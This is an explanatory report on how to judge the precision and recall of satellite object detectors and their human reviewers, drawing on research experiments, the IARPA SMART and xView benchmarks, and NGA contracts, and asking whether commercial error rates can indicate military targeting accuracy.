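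### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

The reviewers in the missile search rejected more than 99 per cent of the software's candidates, so they clearly did not just agree with it. However, they soon learned that nearly every candidate was wrong, whereas someone checking aircraft detections with a precision of 0.87 learns that most are correct.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US tested how a model's errors affect people's decisions. They asked volunteers recruited online to look for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes on a cloudy background. One group worked without assistance and found about 74 per cent of the Ts. In the next experiment, 208 people saw boxes that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves so that they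 could control how often the boxes were right, from 50 to 95 per cent of the time.

Correct boxes helped people a great deal in finding the letter T. When there was no T and the box was around another letter, people only had to look inside it to see the mistake. Nearly everyone caught it when the model was often wrong, but when the model was 95 per cent accurate, people checked less carefully and accepted significantly more of these false alarms.

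Missed targets did more harm. When the model missed a T, people who saw its boxes were less likely to find the letter than people who worked without boxes. Telling people to take extra care with images that had no target made them better at finding the Ts the model had missed, but changing the emphasis barely improved their ability to spot false alarms. The letters are very different from satellite images, and the volunteers were not analysts.

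*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) found less harm in an experiment with real satellite images. Ninety online volunteers looked for McDonald's restaurants in grey images of American towns, a third of which had no restaurant. They found 18 per cent of the restaurants unaided, 29 per cent with red boxes from a neural network, and 34 per cent with red shading that showed how confident the network was at each point. Both kinds of cue also made people more likely to mark a restaurant where there was none. On a standard measure of the ability to tell targets from everything else, people with cues did better than unaided people or the network alone.

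In a companion experiment, where a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, boxes did not make people worse at finding restaurants that the network had failed to mark. One likely reason for the difference from the Sandia result is that these images had about six boxes each and at most one restaurant, so volunteers could see that most boxes were wrong. The instructions in an earlier round had also warned that the restaurant might be outside all the boxes. The Sandia volunteers saw at most one box, and it was usually right. If this explanation is correct, an analyst is most likely to overlook a missed aircraft when the software is good and draws few boxes.

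Other experiments fit this pattern. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tracked people's eyes as they searched pictures for armed people. Software cues reduced false alarms but did not significantly change the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them. According to *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), which tested cues in an augmented-reality headset, earlier research found that people notice a machine's false alarms more readily than its misses.

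Practice may also improve accuracy more than an automated aid does. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, people completed two rounds without the aid and were right 70 per cent of the time in the first and 84 per cent in the second. With the aid, they were right 81 or 82 per cent of the time, depending on whether it was set to raise few or many false alarms. Comparing the aided rounds with only the first unaided round would have made it seem that the software improved accuracy by 11 or 12 points.

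How much reviewers defer to high scores is harder to measure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive possible matches in order of the computer's score. The researchers secretly shuffled the list, and the examiners' attention still followed the order of the list. Planet's viewer also shows reviewers the score of each detection of new construction.

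The Wisconsin figures may reflect something similar. If all rejected detections were false, as the researchers assumed, screening multiplied the odds that a detection was real by about ten for scores of 0.5 to 0.6, but only by about two for scores above 0.8. The staff may have been more lenient with high scores. It is just as possible that the false detections with the highest scores also look the most like manure to a person, in which case hiding the scores from reviewers would not help.

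### When review makes results reliable

KSAT and EMSA mention human experts or supervision when they describe their services, and customers may conclude that the results are reliable. That conclusion depends on four assumptions about the reviewer, any one of which can be false even if the others are true.

Reviewers can confirm a detection reliably only if the image shows enough detail. A missile site 250 metres across is 250 pixels wide at 1 metre per pixel, while the vessel in Planet's sample record is nine pixels long. The Missouri novices' success with missile sites is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could confirm such a vessel. In the Edinburgh photographs, 48 per cent of reviewers' mistakes involved objects that took up less than a tenth of the picture. There is little comparable research on overhead images. Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Human Performance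 for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, tested how people's counts depended on the size, colour and clarity of the objects, partly because so few researchers had studied how people search such images.

Image detail also limits what the reviewer can confirm. The Missouri team often could not tell from a single image whether a missile site was active, because crews move the launchers between sites or hide them in nearby buildings. A "confirmed" site was therefore a place laid out as a missile site, whether or not it had missiles.

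The second premise is that the reviewer judges independently of the software and of other reviewers. The value of a second opinion depends on it. If two people with the assumed rates of 0.95 and 0.20 check the aircraft detections independently, and the company delivers only what both accept, false alarms almost disappear:

| Rule | Aircraft passed on | False alarms passed on | Precision | Recall |
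|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 74 | 2.3 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Both must accept | 70 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Either may accept | 78 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

If the second reviewer copies the first, the company pays twice and gets the result in the top row. The same happens, less visibly, when both reviewers learned from the same examples and are fooled by the same shadows. The school-mapping interface makes independence harder because it can show reviewers the model's probability, and a heatmap of what influenced it, before they decide. A company could measure its reviewers' independence, and also a and b directly, by adding detections with known answers to their queue, some with misleading scores.

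Slower review is not necessarily more accurate, at least over a short session. The two experienced reviewers in the missile search got identical results, though one took more than twice as long. In Edinburgh, people took only 2.2 seconds even on borderline boxes. But none of the missile reviewers spent more than an hour on the whole task, while analysts may have to work a full shift in which almost no detections are real. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes the military equivalent at sea, where operators inspect sonar images of the ocean floor and may get through an entire dataset without finding a threat. People generally miss more targets when targets are rare, as Matzen and colleagues point out, so reviewers may be most likely to miss real ships in quiet waters, where each one matters most.

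The reviewer needs better information than the model had. This was probably the main reason the screeners in Wisconsin succeeded. The model detected a dark shape on snow, while the staff could look up the same field in summer and find a hedge, a building or a road. The regional specialists also knew the farms. One ruled out the local large farm because the manure in the field was solid and that farm produced only liquid manure. A reviewer at a satellite company who sees only the 3-metre pixels the model used lacks this advantage, unless the company also supplies a sharper image, an earlier image or the ship's radio broadcasts.

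## Independent tests: government evaluations and open datasets

Planet measured its published precision and recall on images it had labelled itself. A firm that runs its own test can be honest and still get a flattering result, because it can see the answers while it develops the model. Suppose a firm trains 20 versions of a ship detector, each with a true recall of 0.84, and tests them all on the same 200 ships. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will have a measured recall of about 0.89 by chance, and the firm will probably sell that version. Versions of one model tend to miss the same ships, so the real effect is smaller, but the firm may also choose the threshold and the minimum object size after seeing which settings raise the score.

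An outside tester can stop a firm from fitting its models to the test by withholding the labels. The firm hands over its software, and the tester runs it on images whose labels the firm has never seen. An open dataset such as xView offers less protection because developers can see the labels and adjust their models to fit them. Its labels still come from people outside the firm, and anyone can repeat the test.

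### A search for construction sites

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, kept some of the answers secret in its SMART programme. IARPA (2022) said that satellites were producing more images than analysts could review, and named BlackSky as one of the contractors. The programme's manager, Jack Cooper, said that automated search "won't ever be perfect" but could free analysts for high-priority work.

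Five teams competed, according to Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview*, which describes the system that one of BlackSky's rivals built. Given a region's boundaries and a span of several years, each team's software had to outline every heavy construction site there and give its start and end dates.

*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. A site had to be larger than 8,000 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. Factories, shopping centres and blocks of flats counted, but detached houses, golf courses, solar farms and stand-alone car parks did not, so the software had to identify what people were building as well as detect change on the ground. It could use free images at 10 to 30 metres per pixel, sharper WorldView images and, later in the programme, Planet images.

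The main dataset covers 25 regions totalling more than 4,600 square kilometres. It contains 1,174 qualifying sites with detailed labels and 516 examples of large changes that did not qualify. The teams could train on 17 of the regions. The test team withheld the other eight and compared the software's output with its own labels. No analyst confirmed the detections first, so the scores measure the software's performance without human review.

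BlackSky (2024) announced that it had also hosted the evaluation, with IARPA deploying and testing all the teams' software in BlackSky's own computing system. This need not have given the company an advantage, since a separate test team held the labels, but BlackSky didn't explain in the announcement what prevented it from accessing them.

### False alarms per square kilometre

SMART measured precision, recall, F1 and false alarms per unit of area. The last figure makes it possible to estimate precision in places with more or fewer objects than the test, but customers don't have it for Planet's ship detector.

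One of the regions, near Dubai, covers roughly 400 square kilometres and had over 250 construction sites between 2014 and 2021. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of them and raises one false alarm for every 10 square kilometres. It would report 200 real sites and 40 false ones, a precision of 0.83. In a region of the same size with the same false-alarm rate but only 25 sites, it would report 20 real sites and 40 false ones, a precision of 0.33.

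Goldberg and colleagues added another measure, the share of the empty ground that false alarms cover, because F1 counts detections regardless of their size. If each of the 40 false alarms covers 10,000 square metres, an analyst has to inspect 0.4 square kilometres to rule them all out. If each covers one square kilometre, F1 is the same, but the analyst has to inspect 40 square kilometres, a tenth of the region.

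Such rates matter at BlackSky's scale. The company told investors in 2024 that it was analysing more than 30 million square kilometres a month for other government programmes. It called this more than 20 per cent of the Earth's surface, but that percentage is correct only for land. At one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, a hundredth of the rate in the Dubai example, a single pass over that area would produce 30,000 false alarms. One person would need 250 hours to reject them at 30 seconds each.

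### Two sets of annotators and 50 sites

The test team also checked its own labels by having two independent sets of annotators label the same 50 sites. It drew the sites at random from three levels of difficulty: 20 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard. The team compared how the two sets of annotators outlined the sites, which construction phase they assigned to each date, and how they divided large sites into smaller ones.

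It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Just over half of the phase labels in the dataset are "active construction", so two people who assigned labels at random in the dataset's proportions would agree about 35 per cent of the time. If two annotators agreed on 80 per cent of the labels, kappa would be 0.69.

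Goldberg and colleagues report "substantial" agreement or better, on average, for all three characteristics. On the usual scale, substantial means a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. At a kappa of 0.61, the two sets of annotators would have disagreed on about a quarter of the phase labels. The team acknowledged that the labels needed improvement and said it had designed its scoring to tolerate some of the error.

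The study measured agreement about sites the team had already found. It did not test whether two people searching the same region would find the same sites, which matters more for the false alarm rate. The team tried to use official construction records, but these were often incomplete or unavailable, so people searched years of old Google Earth images instead and may have missed some sites.

Annotators also had trouble telling the stages of construction apart. The programme had planned a longer list of phases but reduced it to four because the available images often did not show enough to distinguish finer ones. A person confirming detections from the same images would face the same limit.

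### BlackSky's results

Goldberg and colleagues do not report any team's scores. They left detailed results for a later publication and said only that identifying the phase of construction and predicting its end remained challenging. Kitware's overview explains how its software works but also gives no scores.

BlackSky's 2024 announcement also gives no accuracy figure. The company had won a contract for the third and final phase of SMART, which was meant to move the technology into other government programmes. It said its software had detected and classified more than two million changes at 120,000 sites "with a high degree of accuracy". The contract shows that IARPA considered BlackSky's work worth continuing, but not how many construction sites the software missed.

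Part of the test is now public. The dataset's page, which IARPA (2025) lists as open access, has the labels and links to the scoring code. Anyone can score a new detector the same way, but the released labels are no longer a blind test for a developer who has trained on them.

### Average precision on xView

xView has a longer published record. When Lam and colleagues released the dataset in 2018, they trained a standard detector on it to give later researchers a baseline. The best of their three versions reached a mean average precision of 0.26. It had trained on image tiles of several sizes, while a version that saw only tiles 300 pixels wide reached 0.15. An average construction site in xView covers 373,000 pixels, equal to a square about 610 pixels wide, so a 300-pixel tile shows only a piece of it. Adding larger tiles raised the score for construction sites from 0.02 to 0.17.

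Scores varied even more between classes. Passenger and cargo planes scored 0.67, while pickup trucks scored less than 0.01 in all three versions, although the dataset contains more than a thousand of them. Lam and colleagues noted that the software did best on large objects against plain backgrounds, such as aircraft on runways. Small cars scored lower than some larger objects that were much rarer in the dataset.

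None of these numbers is an error rate. To calculate average precision for one class, a tester ranks the detections by confidence score and works down the list. In the invented example below, an image contains four trucks and the software returns five detections.

| Rank | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No truck | 0.50 | 0.25 |
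| 3 | Truck | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No truck | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Truck | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The tester records the precision each time the software finds another truck (1.00, 0.67 and 0.60), enters zero for the truck it never found, and averages the four values to get 0.57. Some scoring programs smooth the precision values first, but the principle is the same. A customer who accepted the whole list would get a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, and one who accepted only the top detection would get 1.00 and 0.25. No customer would see a precision or recall of 0.57.

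Very different detectors can therefore have the same score. A class score of 0.26 could mean that the software found 26 per cent of the objects with no false alarms, or that it found every object but added nearly three false alarms for each one, spread evenly through the ranking. An analyst checking only the software's detections could remove the false alarms in the second case, but could not recover the missing 74 per cent of objects in the first.

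Software can score low on a class because it mislabels objects it has detected. If it draws a perfect box around a pickup truck but labels it a small car, the tester records a missed pickup and a false small car. Pickup trucks scored less than 0.01, but the software may have detected some of them and labeled them as something else.

The mean over all 60 classes gives each class equal weight, so a class with a few hundred labelled objects counts as much as buildings, which have hundreds of thousands. A detector could find most of the objects in xView and still have a low mean because it did badly on dozens of rare classes.

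### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues trained the same eleven detectors on three overhead datasets. SWIN, the best of them on xView, had an F1 of 0.34 on that dataset, 0.69 on DOTA and 0.82 on RarePlanes, a set of aircraft images. The dataset affected the score far more than the choice between the leading detectors did, so a score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Planet's F1 of 0.86 for ships doesn't show that its software is better than SWIN, because Planet tested one kind of object above a minimum size and xView has 60 kinds of all sizes.

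Hurt and colleagues also report an "optimal F1", which seems to be the score at the threshold that gives the best result on the test. A customer has to choose a threshold before knowing the answers, so they will usually do somewhat worse.

Other researchers' reported scores on xView are not comparable. *Combining Transformers and CNNs for Efficient Object Detection in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Drapier, Chetouani and Chateigner, 2025) reports a score of 32.95 per cent and an improvement of 11.46 over earlier methods, but its abstract does not name the measure. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (Moretti, Jin and Mario, 2026) describes its score of 22.7 per cent as state of the art, although it is lower than both Drapier's score and the 2018 baseline.

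*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports much higher figures because its task was easier. The researchers merged many of xView's classes into aircraft, vehicles and vessels, and accepted any box with an overlap score above 0.1. A box of the right size could therefore be off to one side by four fifths of the object's width and still count. The detector's accuracy was 86 per cent for aircraft, 78 per cent for vessels and 77 per cent for vehicles.

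| Test on xView | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues, 2018 | Mean average precision, 60 classes | 0.26 |
| Hurt and colleagues, 2025 | Mean average precision at an overlap of 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Hurt and colleagues, 2025 | F1 | 0.34 |
| Drapier and colleagues, 2025 | Not named in the abstract | 0.33 |
| Moretti and colleagues, 2026 | Mean average precision at an overlap of 0.5 | 0.23 |
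| *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, 2026 | Accuracy at an overlap of 0.1, three broad classes | 0.77 to 0.86 |

The table is not reliable evidence that detectors hardly improved in eight years, because the tests differ in more than the measure. xView's makers withheld the labels for one set of images to score their original competition, so researchers using the public labels may split those images into training and test sets differently. Researchers also cut the images into tiles of different sizes, and a change in tile size alone nearly doubled the baseline's score. Errors in the labels limit how high any detector can score.

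A customer might want to know whether the software detects an aircraft or a ship at all, and the last row comes closest to measuring that. Most errors by the detector in that row were misses, which a reviewer who only confirms detections cannot correct.

A newer use of xView is to ask an AI model questions about a whole image, such as how many aircraft it shows. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) describes 1,350 such questions about 656 images. When the correct answer is that an image contains no ships, the researchers required it to contain some other labelled object. This avoids trivially easy questions, but it leaves out the empty sea and farmland where false alarms outnumber real objects. The researchers also left buildings out of the counting questions, because in dense areas it's unclear where one building ends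 and the next begins.

### Orbital Insight's cranes

Orbital Insight gives no error rates for the detectors it sells, but it published scores for an experiment on xView. *Using Synthetic Imagery to Train Detection Models of Rare Objects* (2021) describes the work, which NGA funded. The aim was to train a detector for objects so rare that few real images of them exist. The company chose three kinds of crane as stand-ins and, with its partner Rendered.ai, made more than 500,000 artificial images of the cranes from 3D models.

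A detector trained on artificial images can learn artifacts of the graphics software instead of the shape of a crane. Orbital Insight therefore used another neural network, a CycleGAN, to make the artificial images look like xView's. To simulate a shortage of training examples, it also trained on the smaller of xView's two public sets and tested on the larger, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The table gives average precision out of 100.

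| Training images | Crane truck | Tower crane | Mobile crane | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 10.6 | 9.75 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| Artificial only | 7.7 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 14.3 |
| Artificial, then real | 20.1 | 30.1 | 14.8 | 25.9 |

The overall figures are higher than the average of the three classes, probably because they use only the loosest overlap threshold, 0.15. A detector trained on artificial and real images together did no better than the average of two detectors trained on each type separately. But training on artificial images first and then on real ones roughly doubled the score for crane trucks and tripled it for the others, compared with training on real images alone.

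Even so, the scores are low, and the scoring was generous. Orbital Insight averaged over overlap cut-offs from 0.15 to 0.50 instead of the usual 0.50 to 0.95, and it reported each detector's highest score. If it chose those scores by looking at the test results, they are partly luck, as with the 20 ship detectors. The gain from artificial images is too large to be luck alone, but it may be smaller on images from other satellites because the CycleGAN learned to imitate xView specifically.

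Orbital Insight concluded in a report to a government funder that the scores were "still below what would be required for a deployed system". This is more useful than the "best in class" claim in its sales material. The crane results do not show how well the company's commercial car and aircraft detectors worked, since those were trained on far more real examples.

### Counting and naming aircraft

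RarePlanes contains 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft in 253 WorldView-3 scenes from 112 locations, according to *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* (2023). Each aircraft has one of seven role labels, three civilian and four military.

Hurt and colleagues found that a detector called CO-DETR had an average recall of 98 per cent on this dataset at an overlap of 0.5, but its best F1 was only 0.71. The recall figure includes correct boxes even if their confidence scores are very low. The software had drawn a box around nearly every aircraft, but it could not separate the good boxes from the bad ones by score. A low confidence threshold followed by human confirmation should help most in this situation, as long as the number of bad boxes is manageable.

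Multimodal language models, which are general-purpose AI systems that accept images and text, can attempt the same task without training on satellite images. Tanner (2026), in *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model*, reports on a test of nine such models by Innodata, a company that sells training data. The models counted the aircraft in 300 small images from RarePlanes and assigned them to the seven roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted correctly nearly 88 per cent of the time, compared with between 74 and 80 per cent for most of the others. It assigned roles correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with between 25 and 33 per cent for most of the others. Choosing among seven roles at random would be correct about 14 per cent of the time.

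A correct count can hide a miss and a false alarm that cancel out, and it doesn't show an analyst where to look. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have examined whether language models can also locate objects. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Multimodal LLMs for Object Localization in Earth Observation Imagery*, note that these models have generally struggled with fine detail and spatial reasoning, though newer ones can give objects' positions. *Foundation Models for Remote Sensing* (2025) attributes part of this weakness to training on ordinary web images, which look very different from overhead images.

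Tanner says the models did poorly on roles because they lack an internal understanding of physical size. They often confused large and small civilian transports, which differ mainly in length. But the models did not have the ground sample distance, so they could not directly convert pixels to metres. A person given the same picture without a scale would also have to guess from the surroundings. Tanner argues that the gap is "not a prompting problem", yet also mentions early results suggesting that better prompts, including ones that state the scale, can improve performance. Until a test compares the same models with and without the scale, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

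AI companies have since replaced the models in this test. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), updated in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3, a difference within the variation between runs. The benchmark tests general counting and does not use RarePlanes, so the rise from 88 to 93 per cent does not measure progress on aircraft or show whether current models are any better at naming them.

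### Checking what customers receive

None of these tests measured a commercial product as customers receive it. BlackSky says it built lessons from SMART into Spectra, the platform it sells, but Spectra may use different images, thresholds and human checks. Even if IARPA published BlackSky's scores, they would apply only to the software BlackSky submitted.

A check of a delivered product has to start from the delivered file. Visiting the places, as the volunteers in Wisconsin did, gives the best evidence but is rarely possible at sea or abroad. A customer could instead buy detections of the same water on the same morning from two firms and compare them. Suppose one firm reports 80 ships, the other reports 70, and 56 of them match. If every detection is real and the firms miss ships independently of each other, the number of ships present is about:

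80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100

The firms' recall would then be 0.80 and 0.70. Both assumptions will be somewhat wrong. False alarms rarely match, so they make the total look too high and recall too low. Small or faint ships that both firms miss have the opposite effect. A person can reduce the first error by examining the 38 detections that only one firm reported, which is much less work than checking all 94 separate objects, but this does not correct for the ships that both firms missed.

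## Whether commercial figures can stand in for military error rates

The US armed forces do not regularly publish how often their image-recognition software, or the analysts who check it, make mistakes. An outsider who wants an estimate may argue from commercial evidence instead:

1. Commercial and military software look for the same kinds of object.
2. They search the same kinds of image.
3. The conditions are alike, including the weather, how common the objects are and how hard anyone tries to hide them.
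4. The commercial figures describe the detections that remain after people have checked them.
5. Commercial and military reviewers work in the same way.
6. Commercial error rates are therefore close to military ones.

The premises do not have to be exactly true. If military images were twice as sharp as commercial ones, and somebody had measured how much this improves recall, an outsider could adjust the commercial figure. Large differences that nobody outside the military has measured make the commercial figure an unreliable substitute.

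### The same firms on both sides

The best support for using commercial figures in place of military error rates is that the US government buys detections from the companies that sell them commercially. NGA does this mainly through Luno, a pair of five-year contracts together worth up to $490 million. In January 2024, it invited bids for Luno A, under which it would buy unclassified computer vision for monitoring economic activity, the environment and military capabilities (NGA, 2024). A year later, it chose 13 companies to compete for orders under Luno B, including Planet, BlackSky, Maxar, Ursa Space and Airbus (NGA, 2025).

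In July 2025, NGA (2025) announced a $24.4 million order for BlackSky to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars at specific places, and to report changes in them. Ursa won a $21 million order to detect and identify objects and send alerts when they move. Maxar already had an order for $3.5 million. BlackSky's $24.4 million is the maximum over four years, and the initial award was $2 million, according to Via Satellite's *NGA Awards BlackSky Potential $24M Luno A Task Order for AI-Based Analytics* (2025). BlackSky won another Luno A order in September 2025, to detect change in general. When NGA renewed the monitoring work in March 2026, BlackSky said the work covered ports, airfields, railways and military installations, and that the company was monitoring more than 14 million square kilometres for the agency.

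None of these announcements includes an accuracy requirement. Vantor's *Maxar Awarded Contract by NGA to Deliver AI-Powered Object Detection Services* (2025) describes "extremely tight delivery timelines", with results due within hours of each image. It names a separate company, Enabled Intelligence, that helps validate the models, but gives no validation results. The contracts may well set a minimum precision or recall, but outsiders can't tell whether NGA requires 0.8 or 0.95.

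Luno is also some way removed from the targeting decisions that outsiders worry about most. NGA wanted the data to help analysts "add context to analytic assessments", so a Luno detection is one input among several. Commercial firms are more closely connected to targeting through Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses software to find objects in drone video and satellite images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an army corps developed Maven's targeting software, lists Maxar among the companies that took part.

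Militaries sometimes use the commercial software itself. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *ИИ укажет, кого уничтожить первым. Как выглядит новая эпоха тотального цифрового шпионажа*, that BlackSky is adapting its existing detection models to run inside the closed network of a customer it did not name. An unchanged model would make the same errors on the same images wherever it ran, but the customer will probably use it on different images and to find different things. Adapting a model also changes its errors.

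### Tanks, warships and the classes in xView

xView has an official pedigree. Three of its eight authors worked at NGA, and others worked at or for the Pentagon's DIUx. Yet its 60 classes include no tank, artillery piece, missile launcher, warship or fighter aircraft. Lam and colleagues divided engineering vehicles into 13 types, among them the cement mixer, the ground grader and the straddle carrier, a machine that moves shipping containers. A labeller who followed their rules would have had to call a destroyer a "maritime vessel" and a fighter a "fixed-wing aircraft" or "small aircraft". A tank has no obvious place in the list at all.

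xView has no class for military tanks, which is not a fault, since its makers meant it for general research and suggested uses such as disaster relief. But anyone who estimates tank detection from xView has to pick a substitute class, and that choice largely determines the estimate. In the makers' own test, the best version of the software had an average precision of 0.67 for passenger and cargo planes, 0.10 for cargo trucks and less than 0.01 for pickup trucks.

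Commercial products are closer to military needs than xView is. BlackSky counts vehicles and aircraft at military bases, and Capella publishes separate scores for fighters and bombers. For aircraft parked on an airfield, commercial firms and militaries are looking for the same objects.

Military users often need a more specific identification, however. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, explains the difference in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026). An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, a later Russian tank developed from the T-72. Both hulls are a little under 7 metres long, or about 23 pixels at 30-centimetre resolution, so length does not distinguish them.

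Each extra distinction between vehicle models adds errors. Suppose the software finds 84 per cent of the T-90s in an area and correctly identifies the model of 70 per cent of those it finds. Its recall for T-90s is then 59 per cent, and each T-90 it labels a T-72 also counts as a false positive for the T-72.

NGA also seems to think existing labels are not enough. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images to train its models. Pierson adds that secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need, and that labels go out of date as opponents modify their equipment. A military model could therefore have far more relevant training data than a commercial one, or too little recent data.

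### Other sensors and other angles

The military does part of its work with the same images that commercial firms use. xView's images come from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, and the army's Maven software gives targeting staff direct access to images from both commercial and military satellites. NGA buys the Luno detections because they are unclassified and it can share them with allies.

Government satellites may take sharper images than commercial ones, but their resolution is secret. Sharper images should reduce both false alarms and misses, as the difference between Planet's 3-metre and BlackSky's 35-centimetre pixels suggests. Nobody can calculate the reduction without knowing the resolution.

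The military also uses images that the commercial figures do not cover. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that the project began with drone video and that its developers started training models on satellite photographs only in 2020. Drone video often shows a vehicle from the side, while satellite photographs show mostly its roof.

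An Air Force test showed how much a change in sensor and viewing angle can matter. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described the test at an event covered in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first gave an experimental program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then switched to a different sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" after the switch. Air & Space Forces Magazine carried the story in December 2021.

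The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change lowered the score. The program was also experimental, and 25 per cent is not the error rate of anything the Air Force used in combat. But the result is direct evidence against applying a score from one kind of image to another. Simpson blamed the training data, and the article points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get.

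### Decoys, snow and empty ground

Commercial and military conditions are most alike at the sites BlackSky monitors for NGA. Airfields and ports usually have plenty of aircraft or ships to detect, many of them in the open. A commercial test on similar sites is a reasonable guide to how many false alarms the same software will raise at the NGA sites.

In a search for a few missile launchers across a large region, by contrast, real objects are rare but false alarms persist, so precision falls sharply, as it did for Planet's ship detections in emptier water. Launcher crews also have strong reasons to deceive the software, which container ship owners usually do not.

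Suppose an army has 100 launchers and hides 40 of them in buildings. It puts out 60 decoys that look exactly like the 60 launchers left in the open. A detector with Planet's scores for ships (0.89 precision and 0.84 recall) would find about 50 launchers, about 50 decoys and 6 things that are neither. Its precision would be 0.47 and its recall 0.50. A better detector would find more launchers but also more decoys.

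A test might not reveal the problem, because the people who label the test images might not recognise the decoys either. If they don't, they will mark all 120 visible objects as launchers, and the detector's measured precision will be 0.94 and its measured recall 0.84. Commercial labellers also make mistakes, but not because someone is trying to deceive them.

Snow and rain can make detection models less accurate without any enemy effort. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in the early days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Maven's software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The Americans collected more satellite images, had companies retrain the models overnight and used the long column of tanks outside Kyiv as training material. Soldiers whom Probasco interviewed also saw a model get worse as the weather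 changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Even a genuine military error rate can therefore be out of date within weeks.

War can sometimes make targets a larger share of the objects present. Manson reports that people planning for a conflict in the western Pacific argue that if commercial ships have had time to leave an area of sea, nearly everything still there will be hostile, so software that can find a ship without identifying it may be good enough. The higher base rate would raise precision above the commercial figure. But the argument depends entirely on the civilian boats having left, and the fishing boats that remain may be the ones the software is least able to identify.

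### Before or after human review

Planet's scores for ships and aircraft, the tests on xView and the SMART evaluation all measure software alone. This argument relies on those figures, so its premise that they describe reviewed detections is false. No commercial firm has published the precision and recall of its detections after people have confirmed them.

The comparison could still work if the outsider wanted to know how military software performs before human review. That is worth knowing because analysts probably never look at most detections individually. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, referred to "the millions of detects we get a day" (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Confirming one million detections at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,300 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for about 1,040 people. NGA has also issued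 some intelligence products that no analyst reviewed.

Even if everything else is the same, the commercial figure is a poor guide for a target that an analyst has confirmed, because confirmation removes false alarms and adds a few misses. At the acceptance rates assumed earlier for Planet's aircraft, applying the figures for unreviewed detections to confirmed military targets would overestimate false alarms by a factor of more than four and slightly underestimate missed aircraft.

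### Analysts with more evidence and less time

The basic task is similar in military and commercial work. Maven's software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, and Planet's viewer does the same for its customers. In both cases, a person accepts or rejects the software's detections.

Military analysts can often draw on much more than the image. Defense One (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that "you need to have layers" to tell combatants from non-combatants. More than 179 streams of data, including intercepted signals, now enter the Maven Smart System, where staff work with the detections. A launcher that never sends or receives a radio message may be a decoy. In the Wisconsin manure trial, the staff who screened the detections also had better information than the model, and they removed most of the false alarms. Extra sources may also lead an analyst to an object the software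 missed, which checking its detections alone can't do.

Military analysts may also be more careful because, according to Pierson, they are personally responsible for judgements that can lead to military action. Pierson also says they tend to trust their own reading of an image over the software's, even where the software does better. If so, they probably reject more false alarms than commercial reviewers do, and more real objects as well.

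The pace of military targeting makes review harder. The army hopes its units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Probasco found that one corps, in exercises, matched the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If those 20 people made all 1,000 decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is plenty of time to judge whether a box contains a tank, but the person also has to consider whether the target is lawful and who else is nearby.

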